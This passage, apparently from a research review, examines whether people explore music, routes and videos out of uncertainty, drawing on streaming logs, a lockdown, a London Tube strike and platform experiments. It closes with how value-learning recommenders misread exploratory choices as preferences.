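
The rise is small, at least in the curve they fitted. It gives the probability of listening on play x as

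Φ(0.7952 + 0.0048x − 0.0002x²)

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts a score into a probability. This comes to 78.9% on the second play, 79.5% on the twelfth and 74.8% on the fortieth. The researchers note that the real pattern is less symmetrical than the formula allows, so the true rise may be larger.

In *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) found a similar curve in later Deezer logs, with a peak after about ten listens. They used the first six months of logs to remove songs people already knew, much as Aziz and colleagues did with restaurants.

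The first play of a song matters most for exploration, but the 2022 curve leaves it out because people may play a new song once out of curiosity. The curve also leaves out most of the songs people try. In the 2025 data, the median number of times a listener played a song was one. The researchers acknowledge that someone who plays a song 40 times in two months is probably a fan of the artist. Such a listener may have had little doubt that she would like the song.

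### Learning, familiarity and boredom

A listener's response to a song could rise because she is finding out whether she likes it, or because repeated listening makes her like it more (the mere exposure effect). Her response could then fall as she tires of the song (satiation).

If people's first guesses about how much they will like a song are right on average, learning doesn't change average liking, because pleasant surprises and disappointments cancel out. Exposure raises average liking, since even people who felt lukewarm at first come to like the song more.

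If an analyst keeps only the songs people played many times, finding out whether they like a song can look like growing to like it through exposure. Suppose everyone initially plays a new song through 62% of the time. Half then discover that they love it and play it through 80% of the time, while the other half lose interest and play it through 44% of the time. The average is still 62%. But if the people who love it reach 40 plays and the others give up after ten, an analyst who requires 40 plays will see a rise from 62% to 80%.

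In *Ex2Vec*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023) grouped plays of newly released songs by how many times the listener eventually played the song. They then measured how often listeners heard more than 80% of it. On the first play, the rate was about 62% in every group. For songs played 5 to 16 times, it only fell with later plays. For songs played 17 to 50 times, it rose before falling, and it rose further in groups with more plays. This fits learning, because listeners' first responses did not show which songs they would end up playing most. But it also fits exposure if some people warm to songs more than others do.

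The 2025 curve has a different selection problem. Each point includes only people who listened to a song at least that many times, so the curve can rise just because people who dislike the song stop playing it. The 2022 study avoids this by following the same cases through all 40 plays, although it selects those cases based on what happened later.

The timing of the peak doesn't settle the matter either, because how quickly a listener learns how much she likes a song depends on how much her enjoyment varies from one play to the next. With the diner's numbers, three plays would halve her uncertainty, so most of the learning would be over well before the twelfth play. If her enjoyment varies twice as much as the diner's meals did, perhaps because it depends heavily on her mood, she needs twelve plays to halve her uncertainty.

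Laboratory evidence on how exposure affects liking is mixed. *Discovery Dynamics* cites a meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles, in which liking generally rose and then fell with exposure, but the fitted curve for sounds fell and then rose. It also cites a review in which 50 of 57 music studies were compatible with a rise and fall, though the review used a lenient standard that accepted studies showing only the rise or only the fall.

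Exposure may increase liking by making a complicated song easier to follow. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes an experiment by Gold and colleagues in which people tended to prefer moderately complex melodies to very predictable or random ones. This complexity involves uncertainty about what comes next in the music, which can persist even when a listener is certain she loves the piece. The uncertainty bonus instead concerns uncertainty about whether she will like it.

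Satiation is the most natural explanation for the later decline. In the 2023 study, the typical gap between plays also grew towards the end of long runs, as it would if people were getting bored. But the 2025 study found that people often listened when they repeated a song straight away or returned to it about a day later. People choose to loop a song when they are especially keen on it, so short gaps can accompany high enjoyment even if repetition is slowly reducing it.

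A streaming service could distinguish between learning, exposure and satiation by randomly assigning people to have the same unfamiliar song added to their playlists once, five times or fifteen times, with different gaps between plays. More varied responses with an unchanged average would suggest learning. A higher average would point to exposure, and a lower average that recovered after a longer gap would point to satiation.

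### How listeners enter a new genre

In *Familiarizing with Music* (2025), Moscati, Afchar and colleagues linked the 2022 listening logs of 4,070 Deezer users to a survey that asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how much unfamiliar musical styles intrigued them. They defined genres by sorting 72,555 songs into 128 clusters, based on which songs users put in the same playlists. They counted a cluster as new to a listener if she had played nothing from it in her first six months of data.

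People who said they were more interested in unfamiliar music explored slightly more. In the week after the first six months, those who answered 4 entered about 8.5 new clusters, compared with about 7 for those who answered 1. The correlation was 0.06, so people's answers accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in how much they explored. Seven new genres in a week is a lot, so many of these clusters are probably narrow, and entering one may often be a small step.

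Listeners tended to enter a new cluster through its more popular songs. The first song they heard was about 26% more popular than the cluster's average, on a logarithmic scale. If a cluster's average song has 1,000 plays, the first song would have about 6,000. The first songs were also less representative of the cluster, as measured by their distance from its centre. For someone with a middling interest in unfamiliar music, in the fitted model, the first song is 9% further from the centre than average and the tenth is 24% closer. People with more interest in unfamiliar music started with slightly less popular songs.

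A simple uncertainty bonus would instead favour obscure songs, which listeners generally know less about than hits. Untypical songs are also a poor way to learn about a genre. In the model used for books, hearing a song whose similarity to the rest of its genre is 0.8 reduces the listener's uncertainty about another song in that genre from 1 to about 0.82. If the similarity is 0.5, her uncertainty falls only to 0.94. Someone who mainly wanted to find out whether she liked country music should therefore start with a typical country song.

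Untypical hits make more sense for someone who wants to avoid a bad experience, because many other people have liked them and they may resemble music she already knows. A country-pop song, for example, would resemble what a pop fan already listens to. Moscati and colleagues suggest that people may be moving from a familiar cluster into a new one, which would be generalisation. Starting with the safest songs also resembles the behaviour of participants who avoided the lesser-known card table when overall uncertainty was high.

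However, listeners with no strategy could produce much of the popularity pattern. Suppose a genre has one hit that gets half of all plays and ten other songs that share the rest equally. If a listener comes across songs in proportion to their plays, the chance that the hit is her first song is 50%. The chance that it is her second different song is 26%, and her third 13%, because she has often heard it already. Each new song therefore tends to be less popular than the last, although she didn't try to start with something safe. A better comparison would be with simulated listeners who encounter songs this way.

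The researchers also removed every song that a person played only once during the year, to ensure that listeners were familiar with the songs analyzed. This removes most of the songs that people tried and disliked. A listener who samples five obscure bluegrass songs, dislikes them all and then likes a bluegrass hit will appear to have started with the hit. The study also did not separate songs that people chose from those the service queued, and a recommender may well introduce a genre through its hits. The results are therefore only weak evidence against a bonus.

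### Discoveries on Spotify

In *The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify* (2022), Mok, Way and colleagues analyzed more than eight billion plays by 100,000 paying subscribers in the United States from 2016 to 2019. They counted a song as a discovery the first time it appeared in a person's record. They also measured weekly turnover, the share of a week's plays that went to songs the person had not played the week before. Both measures ignore plays of less than 30 seconds, so a song that someone tries and quickly skips does not count.

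After 10,000 plays, the average person had heard 2,668 different songs. Someone who picked at random from a fixed list of that many songs would have heard nearly all of them by then and would find few new ones. Real listeners kept discovering songs at a fairly steady rate, so a fixed list does not describe their behaviour, though it could explain a fall in new restaurants.

The number of discoveries was mostly stable after the first year, except for music from before 2014. Discoveries became a smaller share of some kinds of listening during the first two years, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people explored less with experience, because they also had a growing collection of songs they had already found and could replay.

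Listeners discovered new songs in bursts. Mok and colleagues shuffled the songs within each person's history and found that the weekly discovery rate varied less in the real history than in the shuffled one for only 12% of people. Albums could explain part of this, since a person who plays one new album a month makes about a dozen discoveries in one sitting, and shuffling spreads them out. Weeks with many discoveries also tended to follow one another, but a gradual decline in discovery would produce the same pattern by grouping those weeks at the start of the record. Even real bursts might come from boredom, a trip abroad or a new playlist, as well as from a wish to learn.

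Christmas music shows the clearest seasonal pattern. In December it made up 2.8% of discoveries among the youngest listeners and 6.6% among the oldest, but in January it made up less than 0.2% in every age group. A carol counts as a discovery the first time a person streams it, even if she has heard it in shops every winter.

Turnover rose before the holidays, dipped in Christmas week and jumped afterwards, when people went back to their usual music. Returning to old favourites is close to the opposite of exploration, but it raises turnover as much as playing something new does. A listener who alternated each week between two familiar playlists with nothing in common would have a turnover of 100%.

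### Conflicting results about age

If exploration is directed, young people have more reason to explore, because they have had less time to learn what they like and have more years to enjoy what they find. Some studies find that young people explore more, but others find the reverse.

In *Headphones on the wire*, Louail and Barthelemy (2017) studied 4,615 regular users of a streaming service in France over 100 days in 2013. They divided the number of different songs each person played by the total number of plays. This ratio averaged about one third, or three plays per song. The ratio rose with age, although it varied a great deal among people of the same age. The data did not show whether the listener or the service had chosen each song.

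Older listeners also explored more in the Spotify data, as measured by the ratio of different songs to plays. Over the four years, this ratio was 16% for listeners aged 18 to 24 and about 26% for those over 35. Young listeners exploited more, turning discoveries into favourites more quickly and replaying those favourites more.

*Discovery Dynamics*, the Deezer study, interprets its repeated-exposure curves the opposite way, as a sign that young people are more willing to take risks on unfamiliar music. Listeners aged 21 or under were less likely than older groups to listen to a song at first, but their interest then rose more sharply and fell faster. However, the curves only cover people who played a song 40 times, and young people may just skip more songs while an album is playing.

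*Soundtracks of Our Lives* (Golubovikj, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2025) used data from Last.fm, a website that records what people play on services such as Spotify. The data covered more than 40,000 people and 15 years, according to the University of Gothenburg's *We get less favourite songs as we age*. People listened to a wider range of music as they became adults and a narrower range later, while their tastes became more personal. Alan Said, one of the researchers, told the university that most 65-year-olds don't set out to explore music.

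Much of this disagreement arises because the studies count different things. Suppose Ruth and Leo each have 100 plays in a month. Ruth plays 60 songs once and 20 songs twice, nearly all by artists she has liked for years. Leo plays ten favourites eight times each and 20 unfamiliar songs once. On a scale from 0 (identical to a person's past taste) to 1 (unrelated to it), all of Ruth's songs score 0.1, Leo's favourites score 0 and his new songs score 0.7.

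| Measure | Ruth | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Different songs divided by plays | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Songs never heard before | 10 | 20 |
| New artists | 1 | 15 |
| Average distance from past taste, counting each song once | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Average distance from past taste, counting every play | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Ruth explores far more by the first measure, and Leo by all the others. Even the last two measures differ greatly, because Leo spends most of his time on old favourites.

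Mok and colleagues found a similar reversal in their own data when they measured diversity by how often a person's songs appeared together in users' playlists. Younger listeners had more diverse taste despite making fewer discoveries, and listeners over 45 came to have the least diverse taste. Across all ages, the correlation between lifetime discovery and diversity was only 0.19. A person can make many discoveries in a small area, such as film soundtracks, or have diverse taste with few discoveries by replaying one playlist of punk, K-pop and bossa nova.

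Here too, old favourites can count as discoveries when people first stream them, which may inflate the figures for older people. The age groups discovered music released since 2014, which older listeners couldn't have known in their youth, at about the same rate, and most of the gap came from older music. Mok and colleagues interpret this as young people being less interested in old music. Both explanations could be true. The gap remained in the fourth year, when older listeners should have had fewer old favourites left to stream for the first time, so unrecorded listening probably doesn't explain all of it.

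Children may affect the results too. Listeners aged 35 to 44 had more discoveries than expected from their age alone, and children's music made up 1.0% of those discoveries, at least twice the share in any other group. The effect is small, but it shows that a listening record can include songs that a parent played for someone else.

### How much of this concerns uncertainty

None of these studies measured how sure people were that they would like a song. Discoveries, turnover and diversity measure novelty or variety, and boredom could increase all three. Leo may have been fairly sure he would like his new songs, because a friend with the same taste had recommended them all. Ruth may have had no idea whether she would like her favourite pianist's late experiments.

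The repeated-exposure curve is more relevant, because people become less uncertain about a song as they hear it, but the curve combines the effects of learning, exposure and satiation. How people enter new genres is the most direct evidence of which unfamiliar music they prefer, and it suggests that they are cautious more than that they like uncertainty. Most of the evidence from music streaming is therefore about novelty and variety.

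A service could test for directed exploration by offering a listener pairs of new songs that it expects her to enjoy equally, where it has much less evidence about her taste for one song than for the other. It would need to randomise the songs' positions on the screen. She might prefer the less certain song just because she can skip it if it is bad, so that preference alone would not show that she wants to learn for the future. A stronger preference among songs that would stay in the catalogue than among songs about to leave it would be good evidence that she does.

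## Travel, lockdowns and platform experiments

When a listener tries a new genre, her record doesn't show whether she was curious, bored or at a party. An outside event can help narrow down the cause if it changes people's options for reasons unrelated to their tastes. Suppose a burst pipe closes someone's usual restaurant for two weeks, she starts eating at another one, and she is still going there a month after the first reopens. The closure very probably caused the switch, whereas without a closure the same switch might reflect a taste that was already changing. A company can go further by choosing at random which customers get a change, so that beforehand they differ from the other customers only by chance.

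The motive can still be unclear. The diner's first meal at the new place isn't exploration, because the restaurant she knew better was shut. If she keeps going to the new one, she has learned something useful, but she may never have been curious about it.

### Music away from home

Kim, Askin and Evans (2023), in *Disrupted Routines Anticipate Musical Exploration*, studied what music people play when something interrupts their routine. They used the listening histories of 44,794 Deezer users in nine countries from January 2018 to December 2020, which included the city of each play.

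They described each song by a vector of 300 numbers, based on which songs people played just before and after it. A person's taste in a month is the average of the vectors for the songs she played. Taste distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between that month's average and the average for the previous six months. It is 0 if the two averages point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

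Suppose each song is described by only two numbers, with every rock song at (1, 0) and every jazz song at (0, 1). If a listener who has only ever played rock starts giving a fifth of her plays to jazz, her average moves to (0.8, 0.2), a taste distance of 0.03. Another listener plays rock on the way to work and jazz in the evening, in a ratio of 60 to 40. When she starts working from home, the ratio becomes 10 to 90. Her taste distance is 0.36, twelve times as large, although she hasn't played any new songs.

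People's taste distance was greater in months when they travelled further from their home city, by about 0.05 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra travel. This compares different months for the same person, so it doesn't come from lasting differences between adventurous people and homebodies. But travel alone accounts for only about 0.3% of the month-to-month variation in a person's taste distance.

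Recommendations are an unlikely explanation, because taste distance was smaller in months when more of a person's plays came from algorithms. Playing fewer songs while travelling doesn't explain the link with travel either. An average over fewer songs is noisier and so tends to lie further from the past average, but the travel coefficient hardly changes when the researchers control for the number of plays and several other factors (0.046 before, 0.049 after).

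Changes in the occasions for listening are a more serious alternative explanation. On holiday, someone may stop playing her gym playlist and return to the beach music she played last summer. Those earlier plays fall outside the six-month window, so the songs raise her taste distance even though she already knows them well.

Travellers also hear local music, and Deezer has a feature that identifies a song playing nearby and offers to save it. A Londoner in Rio de Janeiro might hear a samba in a café, like it and stream it that evening. She already knows she likes it by then, so the play in her record is closer to exploitation than exploration.

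Kim and colleagues found that people's listening shifted more towards the taste of the city they were visiting when that taste differed more from their home city's. Part of this pattern is built into the measure, which takes the similarity between a person's music during the visit and the visited city's taste, then subtracts the similarity between their music at home and that same taste. Suppose a Londoner's usual music has a similarity of 0.8 to Johannesburg's taste and 0.3 to Rio's, and she visits both cities and plays the same holiday playlist, which has a similarity of 0.6 to each city's taste. Her score is −0.2 in Johannesburg and +0.3 in Rio, so she seems to adapt only to Rio, although she played the same songs in both cities.

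### Lockdown in South Africa

Unlike the timing of a trip, the timing of a lockdown is outside people's control. South Africa began a strict 21-day national lockdown on 26 March 2020, while Australia never shut down completely. Kim and colleagues compared 619 South African listeners with 622 Australian ones over 22 weeks, from January to the end of May. All had mostly stayed in their home country.

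The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally. After 26 March, average taste distance rose by 0.025 among the Australians and 0.057 among the South Africans, in standardised units. The difference is 0.032, or 0.023 after allowing for other factors. The two groups had followed similar trends before the lockdown.

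The effect is small, at less than a twentieth of the standard deviation among these listeners. Its 95% interval, 0.011 to 0.034, is also too narrow, because it treats each listener as a separate test of the lockdown when there was only one lockdown. If a popular South African album had come out that week, hundreds of people might have played it, and the change would have looked like an effect of the lockdown. The researchers call the result suggestive. Comparing many countries that locked down at different times would be more convincing.

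Even if the lockdown caused the change, it may not have made anyone more interested in learning what they like. Like the listener who began working from home, many South Africans lost their commute, so songs for cooking or working would have replaced songs for the journey. The researchers control for the number of plays, the share from algorithms, the age of the songs and travel, all measured a week earlier, but not for what people were doing while they listened.

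More time at home could affect listening records in several other ways. People may tire of their favourites sooner if they play them all day. A family sharing one speaker may mix everyone's tastes in one person's record. Someone with a free afternoon also loses less by sitting through a dull album, so they may try more unfamiliar music. That would be real exploration, but prompted by having more time to spare.

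In several countries, taste distance rose again when lockdowns ended. A return to old habits would contribute to this, because the previous six months, used for comparison, now include the lockdown. Suppose a listener plays only rock before the lockdown, half rock and half jazz for two months during it, and only rock again afterwards. In the first month after the lockdown, her taste distance would be 0.02, even though she has returned to her old habits.

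An analyst could answer some of these questions with Deezer's logs, which include the time of each play. They could compare evening listening before and during the lockdown, count only artists the listener had never played, and check how many of those artists the listener still played after the lockdown ended.

### A strike on the London Underground

A strike on the London Underground shows more directly what people do once their usual option is available again. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, studied the strike of 5 and 6 February 2014, which closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of the time. It led many commuters to try another route, much as a free jar might lead loyal coffee buyers to try another brand.

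From four weeks of travel-card data, the researchers kept 18,113 people who had travelled in the morning rush hour on every normal working day and on at least one strike day. Each person's usual journey was the one between the stations where she most often entered and left the network.

The cards don't record where people changed trains, which made it harder to decide who had been forced to try something new. The researchers used three definitions of an affected commuter. They took 6,946 people who had made the same journey every morning for ten working days before the strike, and checked which of them were making a different journey on 14 February, a week after normal service resumed.

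| Definition of an affected commuter | Extra share making a different journey on 14 February |
|---|---|
| Made a different journey during the strike | 5.4 percentage points |
| Usual entry or exit station closed | 2.6 points |
| Strike journey much longer or shorter than usual | 1.2 to 2.8 points, depending on the cut-off |

Larcom and colleagues prefer the largest figure because the other definitions exclude people whose interchange station closed. They say in *The upside of London Tube strikes* (2015), a magazine summary, that about one in 20 commuters kept their new route. But people who changed their journey during the strike may be more flexible. Suppose half of all commuters make an unusual journey on 10% of days and half on 1%, and no one ever learns anything. Some of the flexible commuters will, by chance, have made the same journey ten times in a row. If all of them change their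 journey during the strike, along with half of the others, those who changed will be about 4 points more likely to make an unusual journey a week later.

The figure for closed stations is more reliable, because a commuter's flexibility did not affect whether her station closed. So it is fairly clear that some people kept a route they had been forced to try, but the share may be closer to one in 40 than one in 20.

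These people seem to have lacked information. The Underground map distorts distances, and commuters were generally more likely to change their journey if they lived where the distortion was worse. People on slower lines also seemed more likely to change. Two days is a short time to form a new habit, and some commuters kept comparing routes after the strike. One person who had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf was forced to try another route during the strike and started from Elverson Road. Afterwards, this person explored voluntarily, alternating between the two stations before settling on the new route.

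### Whether commuters explore too little

Affected commuters cut their travel time by about 1% more than others did, which is 20 seconds on a typical 32-minute journey. This average includes everyone who went back to their old route. If one in 20 switched and the rest gained nothing, switchers saved an average of nearly seven minutes each.

The strike added about 4.5 minutes to each journey, or 18 minutes over two days of travelling both ways. Saving 40 seconds a day, the average affected commuter would recover this time in 27 working days. If the savings lasted, the strike may have saved the commuters who travelled more time than they lost.

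To judge whether people had explored too little beforehand, Larcom and colleagues compare the expected benefit of a trial with its cost. If the current route is worth z and an untried one is worth x, the benefit of trying it is the average of

max(x − z, 0)

because a commuter who dislikes the new route can go back. This is the gain from trial in the detergent models. The researchers assume that the saving of 40 seconds a day lasts four years and estimate that it is worth about £380. A commuter who was exploring optimally would then have to dislike trying one new route for one day so much that she would give up £380 to avoid it. They consider this implausible and conclude that people experiment too little.

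The £380 estimate is generous. It uses a study of commuting and life satisfaction to value travel time at about £35 an hour, roughly two and a half times the average Londoner's take-home pay. Valued at take-home pay, the saving is worth a little under £150, which is still a lot to give up to avoid one unfamiliar train journey. The assumption that the saving lasts four years matters more, because the data end about a week after the strike. If the saving lasted only a month, it would be worth about £3 at the same rate. In the journal version, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) say that search costs alone are unlikely to explain the behaviour, but they could still explain part of it.

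Commuters may also have explored too little because they were wrong about the alternatives. Suppose a commuter's usual route takes 32 minutes, and she believes another takes 45, give or take 5, when it really takes 28. The other route looks 13 minutes slower to her, so she would try it only if the weight b on her uncertainty were above 2.6, and even a quite curious commuter might never try it. A better map would help her more than encouragement to experiment. The effect was stronger in places where the map is misleading, which suggests that many commuters were like her.

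### Recommending what makes people curious

Companies can run cleaner experiments than a strike because they can decide at random who sees what. In *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026), Li and Tuzhilin tested a recommender that tries to predict which videos will make a person curious. They start from the theory that curiosity comes from noticing a gap between what one knows and what one wants to know. For each viewer and video, they calculate

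- the gap, or how far the video is from what she has been watching
- the context, or how much she has already watched that is similar to the video
- the reference gap, or how large a gap she has recently been used to.

In their formula, curiosity rises with the gap to a peak, then falls. The peak comes at a smaller gap when the viewer has more context, so someone who has seen a dozen videos about volcanoes may wonder about one on undersea eruptions. It comes at a larger gap when the viewer is used to big jumps. Curiosity is zero when the viewer has no context. For example, someone who has never heard of curling has no questions about its tactics.

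An uncertainty bonus would have the opposite effect, since it is largest for subjects the viewer knows nothing about. The formula fits better with the card-table experiment, in which people preferred the better-known table when everything was very uncertain.

The researchers tested the system in 2021 on one of Asia's largest video platforms. They randomly assigned 516,201 users to either the existing recommender or a version that added the curiosity score. Over a month, the new version raised the share of recommendations that people clicked by 2.75 percentage points and the share they watched to the end by 1.97 points. Time spent rose by 0.71 minutes per recommendation, on videos that averaged about three minutes.

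Random assignment makes it very likely that the new recommendations caused these increases. But they may have worked by being less repetitive rather than by making people curious, since a bored viewer would welcome almost any change. The live test had no group that received equally unusual videos chosen without the curiosity score. On past data, the score predicted choices better than other measures of novelty and diversity did, but people had made those choices under other recommenders.

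The effect was larger for people with longer viewing histories, which fits the theory because they have more context. But they may also be more bored, and the system has more data on their tastes. Age made a bigger difference. The effect on clicks was 11.5 points higher for people under 30 than for those who hadn't given their age, and 13.8 points lower for people over 60. Li and Tuzhilin warn that these recommendations can backfire for viewers who prefer what they know.

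### Recommendations that nobody saw

The short-video recommender on Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, scores hundreds of videos for each request but shows only a few. In *From Waste to Discovery*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses the rest as a source of unfamiliar material. It keeps the highest-scoring unseen videos for 30 days, picks out those in categories the user hasn't been shown in the past 15 days, and puts them back among the candidates for the user's feed.

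In a randomised test lasting more than a week, users encountered 3.47% more new categories and watched 2.62% more videos to the end. Total views rose by 0.36%, which could easily be chance. When the company instead added randomly chosen videos from new categories, users encountered only 0.12% more new categories and views fell by 0.17%. Neither change was statistically significant.

Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to the recommender's errors. In categories that were new to a user, it predicted about 15% more clicks than occurred, compared with 4% more in other categories. They argue that a high score for a particular unseen video means the system has enough information to judge it, whereas the score for a randomly chosen one is mostly guesswork.

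In the random version, users may hardly have seen any of the added videos, which still had to compete in the usual ranking. A new category counted as soon as a user was shown it, whether or not she liked it, so a rise of 0.12% suggests that few of the random videos were shown. The test therefore shows that adding random candidates is an ineffective way to change this feed, but it doesn't show how people would react to such surprises if they saw them.

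The successful version involves less exploration than the word "discovery" suggests. It selects videos that the recommender already predicts the user will like, so it mostly exploits the system's existing information. The videos' topics may not be new to the user either. Fishing would count as a discovery for someone who had watched fishing videos for years but saw none in the last 16 days. The benefit also went mainly to the most active users, because the system had scored more unseen videos for them than for other users.

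### Clicks now and visits later

Clicks and completed views show that a recommendation attracted someone at the time. If exploration teaches people what they like, some of the benefit should come later, as they return to what they found. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from technology companies, reports that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect builds smoothly at that rate, a one-week test would capture about 15% of the full effect and a six-week test about 65%.

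Short tests can be misleading because effects can change direction over time. When YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's level after three months. That ranking change had nothing to do with exploration.

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a longer test on a Google short-video platform with billions of users. The existing recommender ranked videos by its best estimate of whether a person would watch them to the end. The new one used a form of Thompson sampling, which makes random draws that sometimes put videos of uncertain appeal at the top.

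Over six weeks, the new version steadily increased the number of satisfied daily users. Users counted as satisfied if they had at least one interaction that day that a model trained on surveys predicted they would find satisfying. People also responded positively to 1.25% more topics. Su and colleagues say that ordinary tests of exploration often find no change or a fall in immediate engagement, so a company that judged this kind of system on its first few days might well abandon it.

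The immediate rise in clicks that Li and Tuzhilin found doesn't contradict this. Their system chose unfamiliar videos that it predicted people would click, whereas Google's showed people videos whose appeal was unknown. Immediate clicks therefore depend heavily on how a platform chooses its new material.

Su and colleagues suggest two reasons for the rise in satisfied users. People may have found new interests, or they may prefer recent videos, which the new system showed more often. The extra topics fit the first explanation, but someone can like one video about pottery without taking up an interest in it.

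In another test, they removed a random part of the catalogue for some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. A larger range of videos therefore seems to keep people coming back, which gives a platform a reason to find out which of its new videos are good. But a person with a larger catalogue may just be more likely to find the kind of video she already likes.

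*PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a long-running test on Pinterest, an image-sharing service. One group of users sees nothing created after the test began. The other sees new material but loses an equal amount of content at random, so that both have catalogues of the same size. The researchers report that showing new material does some harm in the short term, which later gains in retention outweigh. Again, material that is new to the platform may be familiar to the user, as when someone who always looks at coats sees an hour-old photograph of this autumn's coats.

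*Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) comes closer to users' own exploration, because its recommender takes into account whether a person wants something familiar or something new. Daily users rose by 0.05%, and the gain in satisfied users grew during the test. Matching recommendations to what people want at the time could produce this result even if users learned nothing from the new material.

All these systems also learn from what people click, which makes lasting interests hard to measure. If a user watches one pottery video and the recommender then shows her ten more, her later viewing may reflect those recommendations rather than a lasting interest in pottery. *PIE* (2023) separates the two by showing one group unfamiliar material without letting the recommender learn from their responses. Strong connections between users and creators still rose by 0.55%, so the material had some effect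 even without that feedback.

A platform could build on that design by ending the change completely, as the end of the strike did. It would show a random group more unfamiliar topics for a month, discard what the recommender learned from their responses, and then give everyone the same recommender again. If people in that group were still searching for videos on one of those topics, such as pottery, six months later, the month would have given them a lasting interest.

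## What a value learner gets wrong when it treats a first try as a preference

A recommender has to choose what to show someone tomorrow, and its only evidence may be one pottery video that she watched to the end. It can't wait six months to find out whether she has taken up pottery. The usual inference, which economists call revealed preference, is that she values what she chose above what she passed over. Any program that estimates what people want from their behaviour is a value learner, whether it recommends videos or helps someone order dinner. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that most such programs assume people choose what they like best, apart from some random error. That assumption fails when someone watches a pottery video to find out whether she likes pottery.

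### The size of the error

Suppose diners choose between restaurants A and B by m + b × s, with a softmax rule. The log odds of choosing B, multiplied by the temperature T, are then

(m of B − m of A) + b × (s of B − s of A)

A value learner that assumes people choose by m alone attributes the whole amount to the difference in m, so it misjudges that difference by b times the difference in uncertainty.

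Suppose diners expect to enjoy a familiar restaurant, A, at m = 0.70 with uncertainty s = 0.05, and a new one, B, at m = 0.60 with s = 0.30. If they add a bonus of b = 0.5 times the uncertainty, A has a value of 0.725 and B has 0.75, so they choose B 56% of the time under a softmax rule with temperature T = 0.1. The learner infers that B is better by 0.025, although the diners expect it to be worse by 0.10.

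More first choices wouldn't correct the learner's ranking. With ten thousand of them, its estimate would have a standard error of only 0.002, but it would still put the restaurants in the wrong order.

Experience of B helps. Suppose every meal at B is as good as the diners expected, and their uncertainty shrinks as in the earlier restaurant example.

| Visits to B so far | Uncertainty about B | Share choosing B | Learner's estimate of B minus A | Error |
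|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 56% | +0.025 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 45% | −0.019 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 38% | −0.050 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 32% | −0.075 | 0.025 |

After one visit, the learner ranks the restaurants correctly but still greatly underestimates the difference in value between them. A program that pools early and late orders corrects itself more slowly. B's average share of a diner's first ten orders is about 43%, from which the program would infer that B is worse by only 0.03.

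The error can also go the other way. If b is −0.5 because diners dislike uncertainty, they choose B only about 10% of the time and the learner puts it 0.225 below A. In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2022) allow for both cases by letting the bonus in their user model be positive or negative. A negative bonus is plausible in some settings. The detergent buyers in Sioux Falls seemed averse to risk, and *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) reports similar caution among readers, who consistently preferred less diverse and more redundant articles. No field record has yet given a trustworthy estimate of b, so nobody knows how large the error is on a real platform, or even its usual direction.

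### How an early mistake can last

The table assumes that diners keep going to B, but a program that acts on its estimates can stop them from going there. Chan and colleagues show this with a simple case. A person asks for an option, and a program either provides it or substitutes another. The program records her requests but not how much she enjoys what she gets.

Suppose a meal service always delivers from the restaurant a diner has requested most often. A meal from her usual place is always worth 0.70 to her. Meals from a new restaurant are worth 0.80 on average, but her first one is worth only 0.50, so she goes back to requesting the usual place. The service delivers from there too, so she learns nothing more about the new restaurant. She keeps requesting the usual place, which therefore remains her most requested, and she never switches to the better restaurant.

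The same service would work well for a diner who already knew her tastes and only sometimes tapped the wrong button. Her mistakes would cancel out over time, so her most frequent request would eventually be her favourite, and Chan and colleagues prove that her total expected loss would be finite. They also prove that the loss can continue indefinitely for a diner who is still learning, because a mistaken belief affects what she tries next and can therefore persist.

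In their solution, the program usually provides the option she has requested most, but it also tries every option now and then, less often as time goes on. This works as long as she most often requests whatever has the best average so far. The good strategies they computed for the program typically gave her experience of the options first, then observed what she asked for, and finally provided her apparent favourite. The first stage appeared only when the program's model of her included learning.

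Yao and colleagues asked how quickly a system could learn from such a person if it offered two items at a time and saw only which she picked. They found that the system can still learn, but more slowly if she learns slowly or her bonus stays large. In the best case, a hundred times as many rounds cut the average loss per round to about a tenth. If the user is halfway to the point where learning becomes impossible, the same increase cuts the loss only to about a third. An earlier paper, *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021), concludes that some loss of performance is unavoidable when the system sees only whether an exploring user accepts or rejects each item.

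People who trust a recommender too much cause a different problem. In the model of *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021), a recommender that is already fairly accurate learns nothing from users who follow its advice blindly, because they would have followed it even if it were wrong. Each user loses little, but the losses add up. Allowing the recommender one message besides its two possible recommendations is enough to keep the total loss below a fixed limit, however many users there are.

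### What repeats and ratings can reveal

First choices alone are not enough to tell how much of B's appeal comes from its expected quality and how much comes from the bonus. If B gets 56% of first choices, that is consistent with diners who have b = 0.5 and expect B to be worse by 0.10. It is also consistent with diners who have no bonus and expect B to be better by 0.025, or who have b = 1 and expect it to be worse by 0.225.

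Later choices supply a second equation. With d for B's expected quality minus A's, the two rows of the table for zero and eight visits give

0.025 = d + 0.25b

−0.075 = d + 0.05b

Subtracting one from the other gives b = 0.5, and therefore d = −0.10, which is correct.

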